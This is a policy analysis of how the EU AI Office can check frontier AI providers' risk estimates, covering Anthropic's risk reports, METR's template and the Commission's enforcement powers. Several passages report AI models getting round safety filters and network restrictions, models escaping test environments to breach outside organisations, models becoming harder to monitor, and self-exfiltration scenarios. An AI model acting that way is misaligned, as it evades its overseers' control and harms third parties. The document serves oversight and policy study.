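Many of the factors also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to hide what they are doing from Anthropic's monitoring. The absence of observed sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would have detected any sabotage that occurred. If the claim is wrong, several "low" ratings are wrong together.

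#### A rating that assumed working filters

Anthropic assumes that certain safeguards are in place when it rates the risks from weapons. In February, it rated the risk that small groups would use its models to get known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it cited included filters that check conversations in real time.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how the company retroactively worsened its rating of this risk after it discovered the gap.

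The number of exchanges doesn't show how many were dangerous, and contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous users. Still, the gap shows why an estimate should include the chance that a safeguard isn't working at all, since testing how well a filter resists jailbreaks can't reveal that somebody has left it off.

#### An outside review

In its February assessment of automated research, Anthropic rated as "very low" the risk that AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or produces dangerous AI faster than people can respond. METR, which had access to some confidential material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support that rating.

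METR objected to the argument for the rating, which isn't the same as finding that the risk was high. Outsiders can raise such objections whether a company uses numbers or words. But "very low" had no stated range, so Anthropic and METR would find it hard to establish how far apart their estimates were.

Anthropic's confidence in this area seems to have fallen since then. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models, which made the rating for automated research less certain.

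### How Anthropic argues that its risks are acceptable

In February, Anthropic argued that the risks were low in each of its four categories and that its work therefore passed a societal cost-benefit test. The main benefit it cited was that continuing to develop and sell AI lets the company do useful things, such as making safety measures practical and informing the world about AI.

Considering benefits is reasonable, since a world without advanced AI would miss out on some. But large enough benefits can outweigh almost any risk, so this argument needs a separate upper limit on risk, like the one British regulators apply to workplace deaths. Another problem is that the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in how much Anthropic's continued success is worth.

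#### What competitors do

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Under its current policy, it no longer makes that promise unilaterally. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The policy limits how Anthropic can use this argument. If risk across the AI industry is high and Anthropic argues that it adds little to it, the company must analyse its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its contribution is small.

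That last promise is particularly useful because it prevents a small marginal risk from hiding a large total risk. The February report already discussed the two separately, although Measure 3.4 does not clearly require this. But none of this would determine compliance with the Code, which has no exception for competition. Anthropic could meet the Code's test in its Frontier Compliance Framework while using a different one in its voluntary policy.

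OpenAI and Anthropic partly solve the problem of shifting baselines by using a past year as the baseline. For help with known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares its model to the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year prevents each company from treating its rivals' latest models as part of the baseline.

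#### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 mostly by comparing it with other models. It had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged Opus 5 no riskier than Claude Mythos 5 and applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8.

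Comparing a new model with an earlier one is efficient, but any mistake in the earlier model's assessment carries over to the new one. The comparison also isn't entirely straightforward. In Anthropic's automated chemistry and biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger.

That may well be right. But to present Opus 5 as "similarly safe or safer" relative to Mythos 5 under the Code, Anthropic would have to explain why the higher scores don't count.

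### Numbers that are not probabilities of harm

Some of the numbers in company documents are easy to mistake for risk estimates. For example, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that its internal monitoring found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs.

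This measured rate of misbehaviour would be a useful input to an estimate, but on its own it doesn't show how likely harm is. A rate of 0.01% would amount to 1,000 attempts in ten million outputs, and one serious attempt could matter more than 999 trivial ones. Anthropic found that the attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own, which makes them less alarming. But a model that breaks into a system to finish its task can still do a lot of damage.

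Numerical thresholds cause similar confusion. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models can replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). These figures make the threshold easier to test, but they don't provide a probability that the faster progress would lead to a catastrophe.

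For some important risks, providers have reported only test results. Anthropic's four Risk Report categories don't include cyberattacks or manipulation, though the Opus 5 system card describes tests of both. Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, and much worse at exploiting the weaknesses it found. A version without safeguards fell well short of running an influence campaign by itself.

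### METR's example framework

Companies can use METR's example Framework, written for an imaginary developer, as a template for their own documents. An older version, based on the March 2025 draft of the Code, shows how much of the estimation step a template can cover.

For cyber offence, METR starts with a level of capability that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. It describes an AI that can carry out attacks typical of states, on its own and for no more than the cost of human experts. It then lists six scenarios, most of which have a figure for the damage:

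- A self-spreading program causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage.
- Attacks on a power grid cut off major cities for more than a week and cost over $10 billion.
- A coordinated ransomware campaign costs over $10 billion.
- Spies steal military and commercial secrets. The immediate damage may be below $10 billion, but the technology they compromise cost hundreds of billions to develop.
- A model copies itself out of the company's systems.
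- A model takes over computing power without permission.

These descriptions are much more useful than "high impact", because outsiders can argue about whether a week without power would cost $10 billion. But none of the six includes a probability. METR names public benchmarks that a developer could use to test its model, but says there is no clear mapping from their scores to the capacity for real-world harm. It also lists the "potential scale and probability of harm" among the factors that decide whether a risk is unacceptable, so a company that copied these entries would still have to estimate the probability.

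It could do this by giving each scenario a yearly range with and without the model. For the power grid, an invented entry might read: "0.1% to 1% a year without our model, 0.2% to 2% with it, assuming our filters stop half of all attempts." The company would then need to state briefly where each figure came from. It would also have to find a severity measure for the last two scenarios, where the harm depends on what the model does next.

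METR updated the template in August 2025 to match the final Code, but doesn't present it as ideal and warned that it might still not fully comply (METR, 2025). The updated version's tier for eight-hour hacking challenges is easier to test than a comparison with attacks by states.

### Comparing companies with the Code

In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues) compared companies' practices with the Code's safety and security measures. Such a comparison can show whether a company has any practice that corresponds to a given measure, but not whether the practice is good. For example, OpenAI's statement that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from three risks could easily count as a match for Measure 3.4 because the wording is so close. Assessing quantification would need more detail, such as a range, a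 time period and a defined level of harm for each risk. A grader would credit OpenAI's public framework for its severity figures and Anthropic's February report for treating absolute and marginal risk separately, but neither document's main conclusions include a numerical probability of harm.

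## How the AI Office can check an estimate

A provider's Model Report gives the AI Office an estimate of each systemic risk and the provider's reasons for accepting that risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, usually acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand the evidence behind the estimate, test the model, restrict its sale and fine the provider. It can use these powers fairly easily against a provider whose estimate is missing or careless, but it is much harder to show that a careful estimate of a rare disaster is wrong.

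### The powers in force since August 2026

| Article | What the Commission can do | How this helps it check an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It can see the calculations and expert answers behind a figure |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | It can find out whether the model is more capable than the provider assumed |
| 93 | Require mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can act if the risk seems too high |
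| 101 | Impose fines | It can punish a missing, negligent or misleading assessment |

The Commission can request the documents that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). To check an estimate, it could ask for the provider's spreadsheet, each expert's answers and earlier drafts. If a provider's limit was 5% and its estimate of the added risk fell from 6% in one draft to 4% in the next, the AI Office would want to know which input had changed and why.

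If that information isn't enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after the Act's scientific panel sends it a "qualified alert".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). With the weights, testers could run the model without the provider's filters and check the Model Report's claims about the fully elicited model. The Commission can also make the provider switch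 off logs of the testers' activity, so that the provider can't learn which tests the AI Office uses and prepare its next model for them.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require mitigations if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, so the AI Office would not have to settle a dispute about probabilities first.

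The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum is EUR 600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider any commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider whose careful estimate turned out to be wrong would have a good defence, because an error isn't necessarily negligent.

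On its help page for the Act, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. Some civil society groups want it to move faster. SaferAI is one of the organisations behind a public letter to the Commission. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

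### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The legal commentary site Mondaq gives 29 August, but the requests must have gone out earlier, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent them. 29 August was also a Saturday, and may be when somebody confirmed the requests publicly.

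Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The safety questions covered three main subjects, according to Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services:

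- how providers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
- what access they give external evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These subjects all affect risk estimates. For example, a provider that doesn't monitor its model can't know how many people try to misuse it. But the published accounts don't mention any questions about probability or severity. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55, and some of those may have been about probability or severity.

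The AI Office was still analysing the answers in early November, eleven weeks after it sent the requests. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon about these questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that requests for information always come first but that the Commission could also open investigations.

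On 1 December, Virkkunen said that providers may not continue to develop, market or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its powers to ensure this. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that she was describing the AI Act, but her wording is closest to Measure 4.2 of the Code, which binds only Signatories. To apply the same rule to a company that hasn't signed, the Commission would have to derive it from the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

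As of early December 2026, the only formal steps the Commission had made public under these powers were requests for information. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, market removal and fines follow where necessary. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build up the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

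### Who does the checking

The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office's staff. Its members serve for two years and advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. If an expert doubts a provider's estimate, the panel can ask the Commission to send the provider an information request for the evidence, but the panel must substantiate its request.

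Member states insisted on national quotas for the panel. At least 48 of the 60 members must come from the EU or the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and each member state should normally have at least one. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that every small country had a suitable expert, and argued for choosing people outside the AI companies who had uncovered the risks of advanced models. To check estimates, the panel would also need people with experience in forecasting and in assessing engineering risk, since someone can be excellent at testing models without knowing how to judge a probability.

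The Commission can also hire outside experts for its own evaluations. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect the experts' independence but exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because AI companies are the main customers for this kind of testing. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

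The AI Office is developing a system for scoring how qualified and independent the external evaluators whom providers choose under the Code are. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scores could help a reviewer decide how much weight to give an external test, but they wouldn't show whether the provider drew the right conclusion from it.

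The AI Office also needs somewhere to run tests. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about EUR 9 million for contractors to model the main systemic risks, develop tests for them and build an interface for evaluating AI agents. A realistic imitation of a company's computer network would be particularly useful for checking cyber estimates, because the AI Office could see how far the model gets against defences.

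Insiders may notice problems that none of these tests would reveal. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool for people who work with providers. An employee could use it to report that managers had changed an assumption after seeing a result above the company's limit. Companies that build products on a provider's model can complain through another channel. The general complaints tool for the public doesn't cover the duties of model providers.

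### Seven tests for an estimate

A reviewer could apply seven tests to an estimate, starting with those that need only the Model Report. In the running example, the provider expects 30 serious cyberattacks a year with its model and expects 8% of them to succeed. It assumes that 1% of the successful attacks cause EUR 1 billion or more in damage.

#### 1. Are the terms and the time period defined?

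An estimate fails if two competent readers can take the provider's sentence to mean different things. For example, a provider that reports a figure of 1.4% should say that this is the risk the model adds, in one year, of an attack causing at least EUR 1 billion in damage to organisations in the EU. Otherwise, a reader could mistake it for the total risk, which is 2.4% a year in the same example, or for the added risk over five years, which is 6.8% (1 − 0.986^5). If the estimate is ambiguous, the reviewer should ask for a definition before applying the remaining tests, which require a clear claim.

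#### 2. Do the evaluations support the inputs?

The provider claims its model raises attackers' chance of getting into a network from 50% to 80%. A reviewer should be able to trace the 80% to a test, an uplift study or named experts. It's a bad sign if the provider just copied a benchmark score, if the experts gave their answers before they knew what the model could do, or if the provider's report leaves out an external evaluator's different conclusion.

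The AI Office can also run its own tests, and should start with those that could change the estimate most. Suppose it finds that the chance of getting in is really 90%. The success rate would rise only to 9% (90% × 50% × 20%), and the model would add 1.7 successful attacks a year instead of 1.4. In the provider's high-end case, where the model also makes serious disruption more likely, it adds 2.6. The AI Office should therefore first test whether the model helps with disruption.

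#### 3. Do the parts multiply to the stated total?

The reviewer recalculates the total from the inputs. In the example, the recalculated total matches the reported one, since 30 × 8% − 1.0 gives 1.4 additional successful attacks a year, and 1% of that is 0.014.

Suppose the provider had reported 0.6% instead. A reviewer would find that 20 × 8% − 1.0 = 0.6, so the provider must have left out the ten additional attempts it predicts in its own report. The reviewer should also check whether the provider treated related steps as independent. An estimate given in words can also fail this test if the overall rating doesn't match the cell in the provider's own matrix.

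#### 4. Which assumption would change the verdict?

Here the reviewer works backwards from the limit. If the provider accepts an added risk of up to 5% a year and applies no safety margin, each input would have to change by this much, on its own, to reach the limit:

| Input | Provider's value | Value at which the added risk reaches 5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year with the model | 30 | 75 | 2.5 times |
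| Share of attempts that succeed with the model | 8% | 20% | 2.5 times |
| Share of successes that cause EUR 1 billion or more | 1% | About 3.6% | 3.6 times |

The last input has the most room for error, but the provider knows least about it. An extrapolation from smaller losses could easily be wrong by a factor of 3.6, whereas a success rate of 20% would probably show up in incident records. So the reviewer should question the 1% most closely. A provider fails this test if it varied only inputs that couldn't overturn its decision. The provider in the example is close to failing, because it varied only the success rate with the model to get its range of 0.8% to 2.6%.

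#### 5. Do independent experts reach a similar range?

The AI Office could give several members of the scientific panel the same evidence and ask them for their own estimates. They should answer before seeing the provider's figure, so that it doesn't influence them. It would help to ask about each input separately. If an estimate multiplies three factors and the provider sets each at half the experts' median, its result is an eighth of what the medians would give (0.5^3 = 0.125), even though none of its choices looks extreme.

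Experts disagree widely about rare disasters, as the forecasters in the Active Site study did, so a provider's estimate could be far from the experts' median and still be defensible. The clearest warning signs are an estimate below the experts' entire range, or a series of inputs that all err in the provider's favour.

#### 6. Do providers of similar models differ without a reason?

Only the AI Office can properly compare estimates across providers, because it receives Model Reports from all the Signatories that must produce them. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one provider reports an added risk of 1.4% and the other 0.1%. The reviewer would first convert both figures to the same period, population and baseline, which may remove most of the difference.

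Some of the remaining difference between two providers' estimates may be legitimate, since one might have better safeguards or sell only to vetted customers. But the share of successful attacks that cause EUR 1 billion in damage depends mostly on the victims and the attackers' methods. If one provider estimates this share at 1% and the other at 0.1%, at least one of them is probably wrong. The AI Office has to protect business secrets, but it can ask each provider to justify its own figure without revealing the other's.

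#### 7. Did earlier estimates hold up?

The reviewer compares past predictions with what happened. In the short term, this check is nearly useless for the disasters that matter most.

A few years without a major attack are only weak evidence that a provider's estimate is right. The running example implies a total of 0.024 attacks a year costing EUR 1 billion or more. At that rate, the chance of three years without one is 93%, and at five times that rate it is still 70%. (Both figures come from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events.) If a reviewer initially thought the two rates equally likely, three years without an attack would raise the probability of the provider's figure only from 50% to 57%. Even at the higher rate, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of 25 years without such an attack.

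A single disaster would be much more informative, though still not conclusive. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 2.4% at the provider's rate and 11% at the higher rate, so a disaster would multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by nearly five.

Nobody should have to wait for a disaster to find out. The provider's calculation also predicts more common events, which can show much sooner if something is wrong:

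| Event | Expected number in a year with the model |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 30 |
| Attackers get into the network | 24 |
| Attackers take over important systems | 12 |
| Successful attacks | 2.4 |
| Attacks that cause EUR 1 billion or more | 0.024 |

Twelve successful attacks in a year would be strong evidence against the estimate, because if the expected number is 2.4, the chance of 12 or more is below 1 in 100,000. If 12 a year became the average and nothing else changed, the model would add a risk of about 11% a year ((12 − 1.0) × 1%) instead of 1.4%. Five successful attacks would be weaker evidence, because five or more would happen in about one year out of ten even if the estimate were right.

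These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but one criminal group might exploit the same weakness in ten companies within a week, so a reviewer should count campaigns as well as victims. Many victims also conceal attacks, so a low count may only reflect poor records. None of these numbers can be used to check the 1% share of very damaging attacks, so a provider could predict the ordinary attacks perfectly and still be badly wrong about the worst ones.

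Most of these data would have to come from outside the provider, for example from police, insurers and cybersecurity agencies. Providers can contribute data from monitoring their models after release, such as how often users ask for help with attacks and how often they get past the filters. Providers see much less when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

### Incidents that should change an estimate

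In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations. More than 700 agents based on two OpenAI models took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said three of its Claude models had breached real organisations after somebody misconfigured test environments meant to be isolated from the internet.

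Commission officials said both companies had told them about these incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November, however, Virkkunen said that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If so, the number of reported incidents is a lower bound on the actual number.

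These events should affect a provider's estimates in at least three places:

- Loss of control: analysts used to have no baseline for models acting against their developers' wishes outside a test environment. Now they have a few cases, though they would also need to know how many test runs ended without an incident.
- Cyber offence: an estimate that counts only attacks by people leaves out attacks that a model starts on its own.
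- Safeguards: a provider that assumed its test environments were isolated has to include the chance that they aren't.

An invented example shows how large the change could be. Suppose a provider thought it 90% likely that its models under test would attack an outside system about once in 50 years, and 10% likely that they would do so about once in two years. After an attack in the first year, it should consider the higher rate 69% likely. Its expected number of attacks would rise from about 0.07 to about 0.35 a year.

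A provider might have good reasons to change its estimate by less. For example, the attack may have depended on a setting that exists only in tests, or the provider may have fixed the fault and checked that the fix works. But Measure 3.4 requires Signatories to take information about serious incidents into account, so a provider that leaves its estimate unchanged after such an event needs to explain why. The Commission seems to take this view. According to its spokesperson, whose comments Uuk summarises, the Commission asks in its November questions how the two companies changed their risk assessments in response. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which would make the absence of observed incidents less reassuring.

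#### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

Some legal experts argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions and says the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies.

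The experts have a strong textual argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, and nothing in it ends the exclusion when something goes wrong. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception, but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission can answer that Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing that happens before release could count.

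The AI Office may not need to win this argument to use the incidents. Once a provider releases a model, it has to estimate the model's risks, and it can't ignore what the model did in testing just because the Act didn't apply at the time. The same evidence is relevant to any similar model the provider already sells. The argument matters more if the Commission wants to fine a provider for the escape itself, or to intervene over a model the provider never intends to release.

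### Faulty procedures and unreasonable conclusions

The AI Office can prove some faults from the documents alone:

- The provider made no estimate for one of the four specified risks.
- It estimated the severity of a risk but not its probability.
- It left out a serious incident involving its own model.
- It has no record of how it reached a key decision.
- It didn't update its Model Report when one of its own stated conditions was met.

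None of these requires the AI Office to know the true level of risk. A Signatory can't defend itself by arguing that its model is safe, because it has promised to carry out the assessment as well as to reach an acceptable result.

It is harder to prove that a conclusion is unreasonable. The AI Office would probably have to show that no competent assessor could have reached the estimate from the available evidence. This would be easy if a provider's own experts gave a range of 0.8% to 2.6% and the provider reported 0.1%. It would be hard if the provider reported 0.8%, because that figure is optimistic but some of its experts support it. Even if everybody agrees on the estimate, they may still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, because the Code sets no limit.

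The AI Office can often dispute whether a provider has followed procedure instead of whether its estimate is right. It could send the provider its own test results, or the panel's estimates, and formally request an explanation. The provider would then have to change its estimate or defend it in writing. A provider that ignored the request, or gave a misleading answer, could face the same maximum fine as one that broke the main rules. However, a company with good lawyers can answer every question fully and still keep an estimate that is much too low. The AI Office would then need strong results from its own evaluation before it could require mitigations.

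### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission already enforces a similar duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. They must consider the "severity and probability" of those risks, much as the AI Act's provision on codes of practice requires. The DSA doesn't set a numerical limit on risk either.

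The DSA has stricter rules on outside checks than the AI Act. Platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and publish reports on both the risk assessment and the audit, though they may remove confidential parts. The AI Act requires no such yearly audit, and the Code lets Signatories publish summaries. For the first DSA audit reports, published in late 2024, auditors had no official scale for probability or severity, so they could more easily confirm that a platform had considered a risk than that it had judged the risk correctly. AI auditors would have the same problem unless the AI Office told them what a good estimate contains.

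Enforcement under the DSA has also begun with faults that are easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. The first fine, EUR 120 million for X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

But the Commission has challenged the content of risk assessments too. In July 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products and had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission used a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers pose as ordinary customers, and concluded that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke the rules. In February 2026, it made a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, partly for disregarding signs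 of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night.

Both cases resemble the second test above. The Commission compared a company's assessment with better evidence, some of which it had gathered itself, and didn't need to calculate the correct probability. The AI Office could do the same if, for example, a provider had estimated its cyber risk from general industry reports without properly testing its own model.

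However, the comparison is limited because EUR 1 billion cyberattacks and epidemics are too rare to sample. Illegal toys are common enough for testers to find by shopping, and TikTok can measure how long people use its app. For the rarer risks, the AI Office can check the model's capabilities, the safeguards and the more common events that lead up to the harm, but the last step of the estimate will still depend on judgement.
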